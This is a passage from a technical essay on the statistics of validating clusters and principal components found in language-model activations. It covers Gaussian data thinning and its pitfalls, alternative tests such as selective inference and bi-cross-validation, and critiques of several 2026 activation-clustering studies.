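The split puts half of the large value in each part, so both parts contain a value near 4,000, more than 30 times the standard deviation of the added noise. K-means with two clusters puts this row in its own cluster, and the test between the two clusters gives a z of about 22. The analyst would conclude that the column contains one extreme row and no other structure.

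The damage also depends on how the analyst models Σ. With a separate variance for each column, only the column with the large value is affected. If the analyst assumes the same variance in every column and the table has 1,536 columns, the pooled standard deviation is about 6.5 instead of 1, so the added noise is far too large everywhere.

A robust estimate of the standard deviation, such as one based on the median distance from the median, would be near 1. The analyst could then thin the ordinary rows correctly. The large value would still appear in both parts, but as a visible cluster of one row, which the analyst can report separately.

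### Exact zeros and fixed lengths

Some activations contain exact zeros, which no Gaussian model allows. A ReLU, a common component of neural networks, replaces every negative number with zero. Many sparse autoencoders keep only the largest features and set the rest to zero. One configuration that Simon and colleagues discuss keeps 64 features out of 8,192, so more than 99% of every row is zero.

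Gaussian thinning turns a zero into a random number in the training part and the same number with the opposite sign in the test part. If a feature is zero in most rows, the two parts are therefore perfectly negatively correlated in those rows and positively correlated in the rest. Gamma thinning is worse here, although it seems better suited to values that are never negative. It multiplies each value by a random fraction, so every zero stays zero in both parts. Both parts then contain the whole pattern of active and inactive features, and any false cluster in that pattern appears in both.

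Reducing each feature to active or inactive doesn't help, because no function can thin a yes-or-no variable. Dharamshi and colleagues add that no function can thin a categorical variable either, such as which feature is largest in a given row.

A better approach is to thin the activations before the step that creates the zeros. The analyst splits the vector that enters the ReLU or the autoencoder, rescales each part, and passes both through that step separately. If the two parts are independent, their outputs are independent too. But each part is noisier than an unsplit activation, so an autoencoder trained on unsplit activations may activate features that the original vector would not.

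Normalised vectors need the same treatment. Many analyses divide each vector by its length, so that only its direction matters. The coordinates then can't vary independently, because their squares must add up to 1. When there are many coordinates, this dependence hardly matters if the noise is similar in all of them. If a vector is equally likely to point in any direction in 4,096 dimensions, each coordinate has an excess kurtosis of only −0.0015.

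Normalising by length matters much more when one coordinate dominates the length. If a massive activation rises by 10%, dividing by the length shrinks all the other coordinates by about 9%. The noise in those coordinates is then strongly correlated, and its size depends on their means, so no fixed Σ describes it. The analyst can avoid this by thinning the original vectors and normalising each part afterwards. The test then needs a standard error based on the spread of the normalised test part, because Σ doesn't describe the noise after normalisation.

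### Removing outliers and averaging

Removing the outliers before thinning is the simplest remedy for massive activations. The analyst can drop the first token of every text or the few coordinates that carry the outliers. Choosing these coordinates from the table under study would let the data influence the test, so the analyst can identify them from other texts instead. A few texts are enough, because McClendon and colleagues found the same three coordinates at the top in ten unrelated passages. The analyst has to repeat the check for each model and should look at every token position, because the outliers are not always at the first.

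Removing the outlier coordinates limits the claim to the remaining ones, which may matter if the model relies on the outliers. The evidence on how much it does is mixed. Raman and colleagues tested this by setting the outliers to zero in the early MLP block where they first arise. Doing so at the block's output raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 6.9 to more than 21,000. Doing so one step earlier, just before the block's last matrix multiplication, raised it only to 7.1.

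Averaging over tokens brings ordinary noise closer to a Gaussian. The average of m independent values has 1/m of the excess kurtosis of a single value and 1/√m of its skewness. Averaging 20 tokens with Laplace noise reduces the excess kurtosis from 3 to 0.15 and the correlation between the squared parts from 0.27 to 0.02. Sentence averages like those that Okcu and colleagues clustered should also be closer to Gaussian than single-token activations, but by less than these formulas give, because the tokens in a sentence are not independent.

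Averaging doesn't remove massive activations. If a sentence of 20 tokens contains one value of 8,000, its average shifts by 400, and k-means will separate that sentence from the others. The analyst should remove the outliers before averaging.

### Transformations and other distributions

One could also transform the activations to look Gaussian, commonly by ranking the values in a column and replacing them with the matching quantiles of a normal distribution. This is a poor choice before thinning, because it reshapes all the variation in the column, including any real differences between row means. Using the column's variance as the noise variance then hides those differences, just as thinning with the total covariance does.

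A transformation is more useful when the analyst uses replicates to choose it. If the noise across replicates grows in proportion to the mean, for example, taking logarithms of positive values can make the noise variance roughly constant. The row means, and so the clusters, are then defined on the logarithmic scale. Transforming each column separately also does not ensure that the columns are jointly Gaussian, which thinning a whole vector requires.

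Replacing the Gaussian with a distribution that fits better has limited promise. The theory of Dharamshi and colleagues relies on sufficient statistics that condense the data, and most distributions outside the exponential family, including the Laplace with an unknown mean, have none. If the mean is known to be zero and only the spread is unknown, the absolute value of a Laplace variable follows a gamma distribution with a known shape, which an analyst can thin. But this would help only with questions about how much activations vary, whereas clusters and directions are patterns among the means.

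The Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no variance, is convolution-closed but can't be thinned by addition. The sum of two independent Cauchy variables is also Cauchy, but Dharamshi and colleagues point out that the sum does not contain all the information about the distribution's parameters. The random draw that splits x would therefore depend on the parameters the analyst wants to learn. For independent rows from one Cauchy distribution, they recommend ordinary sample splitting.

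They also leave open how much dependence remains when the true distribution only approximately matches the assumed one. For Gaussian thinning, the cumulant formulas give part of the answer, and the rest depends on how the analyst uses the training part.

### When a large sample is enough

In some analyses, the Gaussian split becomes valid as the sample grows, even if the noise is not Gaussian. Rasines and Young proved this for a set of n single values with unknown means and independent noise from one unknown distribution. The analyst splits the values as if the noise were Gaussian, uses the noisy copy U to choose a hypothesis, and tests it on V. Their theorem requires the following:

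- The noise has a finite third moment, which excludes tails as heavy as the Cauchy's.
- The analyst estimates the noise variance from half of the values, with an average error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.
- The choice depends on U only through m weighted sums, and no single value dominates any of them or the quantity under test.
- The set of sums that lead to a given choice is convex, so if two points lead to that choice, every point between them does too.
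- The probability of the choice is much larger than m^(3/2)/√n.

The proof relies on the central limit theorem. Each weighted sum combines many values, so the sums used for the choice and the estimate used for the test are approximately jointly Gaussian. Because their covariance is also close to zero, they are nearly independent.

An analyst might use the theorem to ask which of five known properties of a prompt, such as its length or language, best predicts one activation coordinate. The choice depends on five sums, so m = 5. Even with n = 25,000 prompts, m^(3/2)/√n is about 0.07, which is only modestly below the probability of choosing any one of five similar candidates, about 0.2.

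K-means does not meet these conditions. It labels each row from that row's own values, so the result does not depend on a few sums. Any exact set of labels also has a tiny probability because there are so many possible groupings. PCA does not meet them either, because its directions depend on squares and products of the activations instead of weighted sums. In the example with exponential noise, the false gap of about 0.43 between the middle and highest clusters stays the same as the table grows, so adding rows makes a false positive more likely.

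## What can other methods of validation show instead?

An analyst who can't estimate the noise covariance Σ, or who doubts that the noise is Gaussian, may want an alternative to data thinning. Some alternatives can test clusters without a known Σ. Others can show whether training produced a pattern, which no split of the activations can do.

### Testing clusters on the full table

Conditional selective inference uses the full table both to find the clusters and to test them, and corrects the test for this reuse. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, developed it for a method that starts with every row as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. Among tables that would have produced the same two clusters, their p-value is the probability that the centres would be at least as far apart as in the data if the clusters had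 equal means.

To calculate this, Gao and colleagues slide the two clusters along the line between their centres, keeping everything else fixed, and find the distances at which the algorithm still returns the same clusters. In one of their examples, the centres are 4 apart, and the algorithm returns the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The p-value is the chance of a distance above 4 divided by the chance of a distance above 2.8, both from the distribution for clusters fixed in advance. This truncates the null distribution, leaving out distances at which the analyst would never have tested these clusters.

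The bell-curve example shows how much truncation matters. K-means splits 200 draws into two clusters whose centres are 1.596 apart, and with a known noise variance of 1 the ordinary p-value is about 10⁻²⁹. Suppose the draw nearest the boundary lies 0.006 from it. Moving the centres 0.012 closer together pushes that draw across, so k-means returns these clusters only if the gap is at least about 1.584. Dividing the probability of a gap of at least 1.596 by the probability of one of at least 1.584 gives a p-value of 0.38. Over many datasets, p-values calculated this way are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when there are no groups.

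K-means can reach the same final clusters through a huge number of sequences of intermediate steps. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, therefore compare the observed table only with tables that give the same labels at every step. This makes the truncation easy to compute but discards information. Their test assumes that the noise has the same known variance in every column. Yun and Barber's *Selective inference for clustering with unknown variance* (2023) allows that variance to be unknown. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023), by Chen and Gao, extends the approach to individual columns, which for activations would mean testing one coordinate at a time.

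The conditional test uses the full table, but it can still be less powerful than thinning. In the one-column table with 200 rows and means at −1 and 1, some row usually lies very close to the boundary between the clusters. Even a slight change in the gap would then alter the clusters, which weakens the test. By a rough calculation, the conditional test detects the difference in about 29% of datasets at the 5% level, while thinning with the correct variance detects it almost every time. Adding rows doesn't help, because the nearest row then lies even closer to the boundary. With means at −2 and 2, fewer rows fall between the clusters, and the conditional test detects the difference about 85% of the time.

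Confidence intervals have the same weakness. Suppose an analyst measures several candidates with noise variance 1, picks the largest value, 3, and wants a 90% interval for its mean. Given the runner-up's value, the winner's value follows a normal distribution cut off below that point. If the runner-up's value is 0, the interval runs from 1.31 to 4.64, almost the same as the ordinary interval. If it is 2.9, the interval runs from about −27 to 3.4. When the mean is far below the cut-off, most of the values that exceed the cut-off are only just above it, so a winner just above the cut-off is compatible with a very low mean.

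The lower end of the interval lies roughly 3/δ below the runner-up's value, where δ is the winner's lead. Halving a small lead therefore doubles the width, and very small leads are common enough to make the average width infinite. In their review, Neufeld and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that intervals of this kind have infinite expected width.

### Testing clusters without knowing the noise

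Chen and Gao removed two of these restrictions in October 2026. Their newer test works with any clustering algorithm that always gives the same result for the same table, and it doesn't require Σ. It has four steps:

1. Take all the rows in the two clusters and subtract their common average.
2. Mix these rows at random, in a way that leaves their average and covariance matrix unchanged.
3. Put the mixed rows back in the table and rerun the clustering. Keep the new table only if the algorithm returns the same two clusters.
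4. Repeat thousands of times, and find the share of the resulting tables in which the clusters are at least as far apart, relative to their spread, as in the original.

This is possible without Σ because, under the null hypothesis, every row in the two clusters has the same mean. All the variation among those rows is then noise, and every mixture in step 2 is equally likely before we account for the clustering.

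The null hypothesis also affects what a researcher can conclude from Chen and Gao's test. If the row means vary smoothly in a Gaussian cloud, the rows follow a single Gaussian distribution with the total covariance, and the test reports a difference in only 5% of datasets. Thinning with the correct Σ would usually report a difference, with an expected z of about 4.6 in the earlier example, because the row means differ. Chen and Gao's test therefore gives more relevant evidence for a claim that prompts fall into separate groups rather than along a continuum. However, a rejection could also mean that the rows form one skewed or curved cloud.

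In simulations with a single group, the test rejected 5.7% of 900 true null hypotheses. With two real groups whose means were 5 apart, it detected 99% of the pairs of clusters that came from different groups. Chen and Witten's test detected 78% with the true covariance and 18% with the total covariance. The newer test could do better than Chen and Witten's test, even when the latter used the true covariance, because it doesn't condition on every step of k-means.

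One of Chen and Gao's applications, to text embeddings, resembles work on activations. They reduced the embeddings of 300 drug reviews, 100 each for depression, birth control and acne, to 20 principal components computed from other reviews. K-means nearly recovered the three conditions, and all three comparisons between clusters had p-values of 0.005 or less. When they clustered 75 negative reviews of birth control alone, the ordinary test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹³ and Chen and Gao's test gave 0.14.

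The two clusters must together contain at least two more rows than there are columns, so activations with 2,880 columns need at least 2,882 rows unless the analyst first reduces the columns using other data. In the paper's simulations, each p-value required up to 10,000 runs of the clustering algorithm, which would take about 28 hours at ten seconds per run. The test also assumes that rows are independent, which would be doubtful for sentences from the same chain of reasoning. Heavy-tailed data caused few problems after k-means but led to too many false positives after hierarchical clustering.

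### Testing the variance that a component explains

Double dipping also inflates the share of variance that a principal component explains. *Inference on the proportion of variance explained in principal component analysis* (Perry, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this without splitting the data. The method assumes that each row has a fixed mean and that the noise is independent and Gaussian, with the same variance in every entry of the table. It then estimates how much of the variance along the observed component comes from the row means.

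PCA sorts components by strength, so each component's strength must lie between those of its neighbours. Perry and colleagues hold the directions and the other strengths fixed, which truncates the null distribution to this range. If the analyst used an elbow plot to decide how many components to examine, Perry and colleagues also restrict the distribution to values that would have led the analyst to include the component. In simulations where every component was pure noise, omitting this second restriction gave too many false positives, especially for the later components.

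The result applies to the component found in this table and doesn't show that a population of prompts varies along the same direction. It also assumes equal, uncorrelated noise, which is unlikely for activations.

### Adding noise but testing on everything

Thinning wastes some of the information in the training part. For example, k-means labels record which side of a boundary a row fell on but not how far from it, and the test on the other part can't recover that distance. Randomised selective inference, which Tian and Taylor introduced, avoids this. The analyst chooses the hypothesis using a noisy copy of the data, then tests it on the original data with a null distribution that accounts for the choice.

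Neufeld and colleagues compared the approaches on regression trees, which divide observations into regions with similar outcomes. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 200 observations and 20 variables at each of three signal strengths. Full conditional inference found the regions most accurately but sometimes gave extremely wide intervals. For regions of similar accuracy, the randomised method gave narrower intervals than thinning, and its intervals narrowed further as the signal became stronger. The added noise also prevents infinitely wide intervals, because the choice never depends only on an arbitrarily small margin in the original data.

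The disadvantage is that statisticians must derive a new null distribution for each way of choosing the hypothesis. The review's examples include regression models and regression trees, but not k-means. Conditional methods, randomised or not, also require a formal description of how the analyst chose the hypothesis.

### Holding out rows and columns together

Cross-validation can avoid the need for Σ by holding out some of the columns as well as some of the rows. Owen and Perry (2009), in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, use this to choose the number of principal components, K. They divide the table into four blocks:

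| | Held-out columns | Other columns |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out rows | A | B |
| Other rows | C | D |

The analyst finds the first K components of D, uses C to learn how the held-out columns depend on them, and uses B to locate the held-out rows on them. Together these predict the values in A:

Â = B (D̂_K)⁺ C

Here D̂_K is the rank-K approximation of D, and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse; multiplying by it is the matrix equivalent of division. In a two-by-two table, if B = 3, C = 4 and D = 2, the prediction is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. This is exact if the two rows are proportional. The analyst repeats the process with other blocks held out and chooses the K with the smallest total error.

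In their simulations, Owen and Perry found that holding out half the rows and half the columns worked well. Smaller held-out blocks tend to give too many components, and larger ones too few. *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning* (2009) develops the theory of the best block size. The goal there is to predict a second table with the same signal and fresh noise, which is close to what the test loss in thinning measures.

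Bi-cross-validation is also robust to some outliers that would mislead PCA. Owen and Perry give the example of a table that is zero except for one entry. PCA finds one component that explains all the variance, but that entry can't be predicted from the rest of the table, so the component doesn't reduce the cross-validation error. A massive activation confined to one token and one coordinate would be a similar case.

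Fu and Perry adapted the idea to k-means. For each k, the analyst:

1. clusters the training rows using only one set of columns;
2. trains a classifier to predict those cluster labels from the other columns;
3. uses the classifier to assign each held-out row to a cluster;
4. measures the distance from the held-out row to that cluster's centre in the first set of columns.

The analyst uses some columns to assign each row to a cluster and other columns to measure its error, so extra clusters no longer reduce the error automatically. The analyst then averages the error over all the folds and picks the number of clusters, k, with the smallest average.

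Both methods avoid the need for a known Σ by assuming that noise in the held-out columns is unrelated to noise in the others. If the noise is correlated, one set of columns can predict the noise in the other, and the analyst will mistake that noise for structure. For example, suppose a table has two columns of variance 1 and every row comes from a single Gaussian. Fu and Perry's method selects two clusters over one whenever the correlation between the columns exceeds 0.5. Activations have thousands of correlated coordinates, so the same error could easily occur there. The methods also give only a number of clusters or components, without a p-value or a test of any particular row's label.

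### Comparing the result with a null dataset

Another approach is to run the whole analysis on a null dataset, which lacks the proposed structure, and compare the results with those from the real data. The choice of null dataset determines what the comparison can show.

In parallel analysis, the analyst shuffles each column separately and runs PCA on the result. Shuffling preserves the values in each column but breaks the links between columns. A component that explains more variance than those from the shuffled data shows that some columns are correlated. This test is easy for activations to pass. In the earlier example of 100 columns with pairwise correlations of 0.1, the first component of 1,000 rows has a variance of about 11, compared with 1.7 after shuffling. The comparison doesn't show whether the correlation comes from the row means or the noise.

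Clusters can also be tested against a more demanding null dataset, a Gaussian table with the same mean and covariance as the activations. K-means with k = 2 leaves about 36% of the variance unexplained in one column of Gaussian data, but about 19% in the table with means at −2 and 2. The Gaussian figure has a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points across tables of 200 rows, so the difference is clear. With means at −1 and 1, k-means leaves 32%, which is only 1.8 standard deviations below the Gaussian figure. The comparison needs no estimate of Σ, and smoothly varying Gaussian means would not produce a false positive. But like Chen and Gao's test, it can't distinguish groups from a single population with an unusual shape. It also can't test the results of PCA, because both tables have the same principal components.

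*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. In its film-review example, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the sentiment of 300 sentences from the activations of a randomly initialised BERT language model. The probe performed better than chance under cross-validation, although the network had learned nothing. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so its activations contain information about the words in a sentence.

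Thinning could not expose the mistake of concluding that the model had learned to represent sentiment. If positive and negative reviews produce different activations in the random network, the row means differ and a valid test should detect the difference. The paper proposes other comparisons for more specific claims. Resetting only some layers shows how much those layers contribute, and using a partly trained model shows when a pattern appeared.

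A null dataset can also be too easy to beat. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a claim that language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. The original study, by Jiang and colleagues (2025), compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, whose embeddings had a median cosine similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used a baseline of answers that responded to the same prompt but expressed different ideas. Their median similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded the original study's main threshold of 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained, but it looked much smaller than under the original comparison. A researcher studying clusters of activations could similarly compare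 prompts that share a topic and format but not the proposed property.

### When clustering methods disagree

The same re-examination shows how much the number of clusters can depend on the method. Jiang and colleagues had asked 25 models to write a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the responses formed two main clusters, comparing time to a river or to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 responses on each of 12 topics and clustered their text embeddings:

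| Method | Clusters found across 12 topics | Clusters in the original authors' data |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture model, 128 dimensions | 22–41 | 42 |
| Mixture model, 256 dimensions | 20–52 | 44 |
| Density-based clustering (HDBSCAN) | 6–17 | 5 |
| Spectral clustering | 4–23 | 4 |

The original authors supplied the data for the right-hand column, which covers 2,150 responses about time from 43 models. None of these results supports two clusters, but they don't support any other number either. The methods define clusters differently. For example, HDBSCAN looks for dense regions, while a mixture model may use several components to describe one irregular region.

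The number of clusters also described the models' responses poorly. When a language model labelled the new responses about time from their text alone, 80.5% contained a river and 13.6% a weaver, with many rarer comparisons. Some responses contained several metaphors. In the original data, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. One dominant answer and many rare ones fit these figures better than two clusters. The original two-dimensional plot hid much of this variety. In the new data, the first two principal components captured only 25% to 41% of the variance.

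Disagreement between the methods is more informative than agreement, which would have been weak evidence, like agreement between reruns of k-means. The disagreement is a reason not to build a theory on there being exactly twelve kinds of sentence, even if the activations do vary in a meaningful way.

### Changing the activations

None of these methods shows whether a model uses the pattern. A researcher can test this by changing the activations, for example by adding a multiple of a direction v or removing each row's component along v, and observing the output. If the output changes in the predicted way, the direction affects the model's behaviour.

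A direction can affect a model's output without being a pattern in the data. Massive activations, for example, barely vary with the text, yet setting them to zero at some points in the model can ruin its predictions. Activations may also differ reliably between two kinds of prompt along a direction that later layers don't use.

Interventions can mislead as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reviews cases in which removing a component had little effect because other parts of the network compensated, so a null result doesn't prove the component was unused. Replacing activations within a chosen subspace can also trigger a pathway the model wouldn't normally use. Some causal methods produce explanations for random networks.

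An intervention is easier to interpret if the researcher compares v with random vectors of the same length, to check that the effect is specific to v, and keeps the change within the range that activations normally cover. Even then, the result is little evidence of separate clusters, because moving an activation from one cluster centre to another may change a model's answer whether the space between them is empty or full of activations from other prompts.

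### Where thinning has an advantage

In the table below, "row labels" means the grouping of the particular rows the analyst clustered, and "population directions" means axes along which new prompts would also vary.

| Method | Needs known Σ | Needs Gaussian noise | Works with any algorithm | Tests row labels | Tests population directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian thinning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
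| Conditional cluster tests, Σ known | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Conditional cluster test, Σ unknown | No | Yes | Any clustering | Yes | No |
| Conditional test for PCA | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Randomised conditional tests | Usually | Usually | No | In principle | No |
| Bi-cross-validation | No | No, but unrelated across columns | PCA, k-means and similar | No | Only their number |
| Gaussian null tables | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
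| Random networks | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Interventions | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sample splitting | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Splitting replicates | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Splitting replicates is better than thinning when every item has replicates, and sample splitting is better for claims about a population of prompts. Chen and Gao's test is also better than thinning if the clusters are large and the question is whether they are more than two halves of one Gaussian cloud, because an error in Σ can't invalidate it.

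Thinning's main advantage is that researchers can explore the training part in any way before running a test. It can also test clusters when the table has far fewer rows than columns, which Chen and Gao's test can't do without first reducing the table. Both advantages depend on a reliable outside estimate of Σ.

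## How would a study of model activations use thinning?

Four searches of a large preprint archive and one of the wider web in December 2026 found no study that had thinned or fissioned model activations. They found these methods applied only to other kinds of data, such as cell counts and survey estimates. Five searches can't show that nobody has tried it, and a team could have used the same split under another name. But a gap would not be surprising, because activations don't come with a known noise level. Kawano and colleagues point to meta-analysis and to spatial measurements from instruments of known precision as other areas where thinning's assumptions hold.

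### A published pipeline

In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models organise their work on maths problems by topic, such as algebra, or by approach, such as checking every case. They gave 3,800 problems from five collections to eight open-weight models. Each model wrote a solution, always choosing the most probable next token. The researchers then ran the same text through the model again and recorded its activations.

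They summarised each solution as one row, called a signature. For every recorded module of the network, the signature contains the average absolute activation over the reasoning tokens, the root-mean-square activation, and the average absolute activation multiplied by the relative size of the module's gradient. For each of the 40 combinations of model and collection, they then:

1. scaled every signature to length 1;
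2. reduced the signatures to 20 dimensions with a singular value decomposition (SVD), which is like PCA without subtracting the average row;
3. scaled the results to length 1 again;
4. ran k-means with each k from 5 to 12 and kept the k with the highest silhouette score.

The silhouette score of a row is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance from the other rows in its cluster and b is its average distance from the rows of the nearest other cluster. The average score over all rows is near 1 for tight clusters that are far apart and near 0 for a random grouping.

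Goudarzi and colleagues first compared the silhouette score of their k-means clusters with the scores of 200 random groupings that had the same cluster sizes. The k-means clusters scored higher than all 200 in each of the 40 combinations, with an average score of 0.204. But k-means is designed to produce compact clusters and random grouping isn't, so k-means clusters would score higher on almost any data. K-means clusters of the 200 draws from a bell curve at zero score about 0.55, although the draws contain no groups. Scores tend to be lower in 20 dimensions, so 0.55 is not a benchmark for the study's scores. For the MATH collection of competition problems, the chosen k was 5 for all eight models. This was the smallest value allowed, so a smaller k might have scored higher.

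Next, two language models read the five solutions nearest each cluster's centre and judged whether at least four used the same specific approach. They found a shared approach in 82% and 77% of the 225 clusters, compared with 6% and 11% of sets of five solutions drawn at random from other clusters. This is good evidence that solutions with similar signatures use similar approaches, because the judges read the text and not the signatures. But neighbouring solutions would also resemble each other if the signatures formed a smooth cloud with no separate clusters. A stricter test would use the five solutions nearest to a point on the border between two clusters. If the clusters are separate kinds of reasoning, those five should use a mix of approaches.

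The clusters rarely matched the collections' topic labels. Only 37% had more than 70% of their problems from one topic, compared with 82% when the researchers clustered the same solutions by their words. Mixed topics alone would not show that the clusters reflect approaches, because arbitrary cuts through a cloud of points would also mix topics.

The last test used 50 problems. The researchers reworded each one twice and wrote 130 further prompts that asked for particular approaches. For each model, they ran a new clustering on the signatures of all 280 prompts. The approach prompts fell into at least two clusters for 60% to 96% of problems, depending on the model. In seven models, 70% to 84% of paraphrases stayed in the original prompt's cluster, compared with 48% in Mistral-7B-Instruct.

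These two percentages are not directly comparable, because one counts problems and the other counts prompts. Qwen2.5-1.5B kept 72% of paraphrases in the same cluster. If approach prompts moved signatures no more than paraphrases do, we would expect a problem with two approach prompts to count as shifted 28% of the time, and one with three at most 42%. The observed figure was 64%, so the requested approach seems to matter more than the wording. But the approach would matter just as much if signatures varied smoothly with it and k-means had divided a continuous range into clusters.

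### Where thinning would enter

The analyst would thin the signatures immediately after computing them, before scaling them. Thinning the underlying activations would be harder, because the gradients come from running the model on the original activations. A signature also averages over many tokens, which should make its noise closer to Gaussian.

Each later step then has to keep the two parts separate:

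| Published step | Problem if it runs on the full table first | With thinning |
|---|---|---|
| Scale to length 1 | Each row's length contains noise that both parts will share, and no fixed Σ describes the scaled rows | Scale each part by its own length |
| Reduce to 20 dimensions | The directions fit noise that is also in the test part | Find the directions in the training part and project both parts onto them |
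| Scale again | As for the first scaling | Scale each projected part separately |
| Choose k by silhouette | The chosen k may suit noise in the test part | Choose k on the training part |
| Run k-means | The test part helps to define the clusters | Cluster the training part and copy the labels |

The reduction to 20 dimensions could distort the test the most. Suppose a table of 200 rows and 20 columns contains only noise of variance 1, and an analyst finds its first principal component before thinning. The table's variance along that direction is about 1.65, so thinning with a noise variance of 1 adds too little noise to cancel the agreement between the parts. With ε = 0.5, the cross-product test has an expected z of about 4 instead of 0. In a table of pure noise with 25,000 rows and 2,880 columns, the expected z would be about 53.

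The leak is much smaller for a strong component, because noise barely changes its direction. But an analyst who reduces the full table first can't be sure which of the 20 components are strong.

Preprocessing that doesn't depend on the values in the table can't leak information about them. For example, *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) discards the activations at the start-of-text marker before any analysis, to limit the effect of massive activations.

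### What would count as noise

Because the models always chose the most probable token, running the same problem again would give the same signature apart from rounding. The obvious source of noise is the wording of the problem. The study already has 50 problems with three wordings each, and these replicates give 50 × 2 = 100 degrees of freedom for estimating Σ.

That isn't enough, because the standard error of the noise variance along a fixed direction would be about 14%. Hivert and colleagues' formula gives a nominal 5% test an average false positive rate of about 13% with 200 problems and 37% with 1,200. Lowering the 37% rate to about 6% would take about 6,000 degrees of freedom, for example from ten wordings of each of 667 problems.

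Goudarzi and colleagues could do better with less work by rewording every problem once. That would take 3,800 new solutions per model, instead of the nearly 6,700 needed to estimate Σ. They could then cluster the signatures from one wording and test the clusters on the signatures from the other. Thinning would make more sense for a group that had only the stored signatures.

The noise may also be far from Gaussian. Between 16% and 30% of paraphrases changed cluster in seven of the models, and 52% did in the eighth. Some may have crossed a nearby border between clusters, but others may have led the model to solve the problem differently. If a model sometimes uses algebra and sometimes trial and error on the same problem, its signatures could form two clumps, with the row mean between them. To avoid this, an analyst could sample several solutions to each problem and treat only those with the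 same approach as replicates, so that the noise is the variation within one approach. But someone would have to identify the approaches first.

With a suitable Σ, thinning could replace the comparison with random groupings. It could test whether the problems in two clusters have different average signatures beyond the effect of wording, and the study could use the test loss to evaluate values of k below 5, including one cluster. Thinning could not show that the clusters represent approaches rather than topics, which the judges and the approach prompts address. It also could not show that the approaches are separate kinds rather than points on a continuum.

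### Two other clustering studies

Before running k-means on reasoning sentences, Okcu and colleagues reduced the activations to 100 principal components, which kept 78% of the variance, and scaled each row to length 1. Thinning would have to come before these steps too, but it does not suit the study's main claim, that some clusters become more common when the model settles on a move.

That claim is about how often a certain kind of sentence occurs, so sample splitting can test it. The researchers could find the components and cluster centres in some of the 95 recorded runs through the grid world, then measure the cluster frequencies in the others. They should hold out whole runs, because sentences from the same run are related.

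Other results suggest caution about treating the 12 clusters as kinds of thought. The density-based method HDBSCAN left 77% of the sentences unassigned. The normalised mutual information between the k-means clusters and labels for each sentence's function was 0.131, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Okcu and colleagues therefore refer to the clusters by number.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that simple classifiers could detect each of six moral themes, such as care and loyalty, in a model's activations almost perfectly. But when k-means and spectral clustering grouped the activations without labels, the groups barely matched the themes. Adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement, was at most 0.032, and silhouette scores were only 0.06 to 0.08. These scores can't be compared with the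 average of 0.204 for the maths signatures, because the researchers had first reduced those signatures to 20 dimensions.

The main risk here is missing real structure, and thinning would increase it. The dataset has 240 moral sentences, and the larger model's activations have 4,096 columns. If the noise is equal in every column, PCA can't find a lone real direction weaker than about 2.0 noise standard deviations in the full table, or about 2.9 after thinning with ε = 0.5.

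The same paper tested whether the directions for the six themes fall into the two groups of three that moral psychology predicts. There are only ten ways to form such groups, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.10 and the test could not have been significant at the 5% level. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this, and notes that the study had no positive control to check whether the test could detect groups planted in the data.

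### A procedure to follow

An analyst who has reason to use thinning could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim and what counts as noise.
2. Estimate Σ from data outside the table, and record how uncertain the estimate is.
3. Check the noise for skew and heavy tails, and remove massive activations by a rule chosen on other texts.
4. Thin the raw vectors before any scaling or reduction.
5. Look for clusters or directions in the training part only.
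6. Run one planned test on the test part.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with new random splits.
8. Repeat the analysis with Σ multiplied by 1.1, 1.25, 1.5 and 2, and report where the conclusion changes.
9. Run the whole procedure on a table with no real structure, as a negative control.
10. Plant groups of known size in that table and run it again, as a positive control.

Writing down the plan before the test prevents the analyst from choosing among several tests afterwards. Qu did this for a second group of patients, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before looking at their data. A written plan can't correct a bad choice of noise, but it lets readers see what the analyst chose.

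Checking the tails can reveal skewed noise, which can create false clusters even when Σ is right. The check will miss problems in directions the analyst doesn't examine, or in prompts unlike those used for the replicates. Repeating the split shows whether the result depended on one particular draw of the added noise. It can't reveal a wrong Σ or a leak in the preprocessing, because these affect every split in the same way.

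### Changing the noise covariance

Multiplying Σ by a larger factor adds more noise and makes the parts agree less. For the one-column table of 200 rows with means at −1 and 1, the expected z is 5.2 with the correct variance, 3.5 with 1.25 times that variance, and 2.2 with 1.5 times that variance. The expected z falls below 1.96 at a factor of about 1.55.

If an analyst thins a table of 10,000 rows with no real differences using a variance that is 10% too low, the expected z is about 4. That looks nearly as convincing, but the expected z falls below 1.96 when the analyst raises the assumed variance by only 6%.

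The factor at which a result disappears is useful only when compared with the uncertainty in Σ. If the standard error of the variance along the tested direction is 2%, a result that lasts up to a factor of 1.5 is safe from error in Σ, and one that disappears at 1.06 is not. A large enough factor will hide any real cluster, so disappearing at a factor of 2 doesn't count against a finding.

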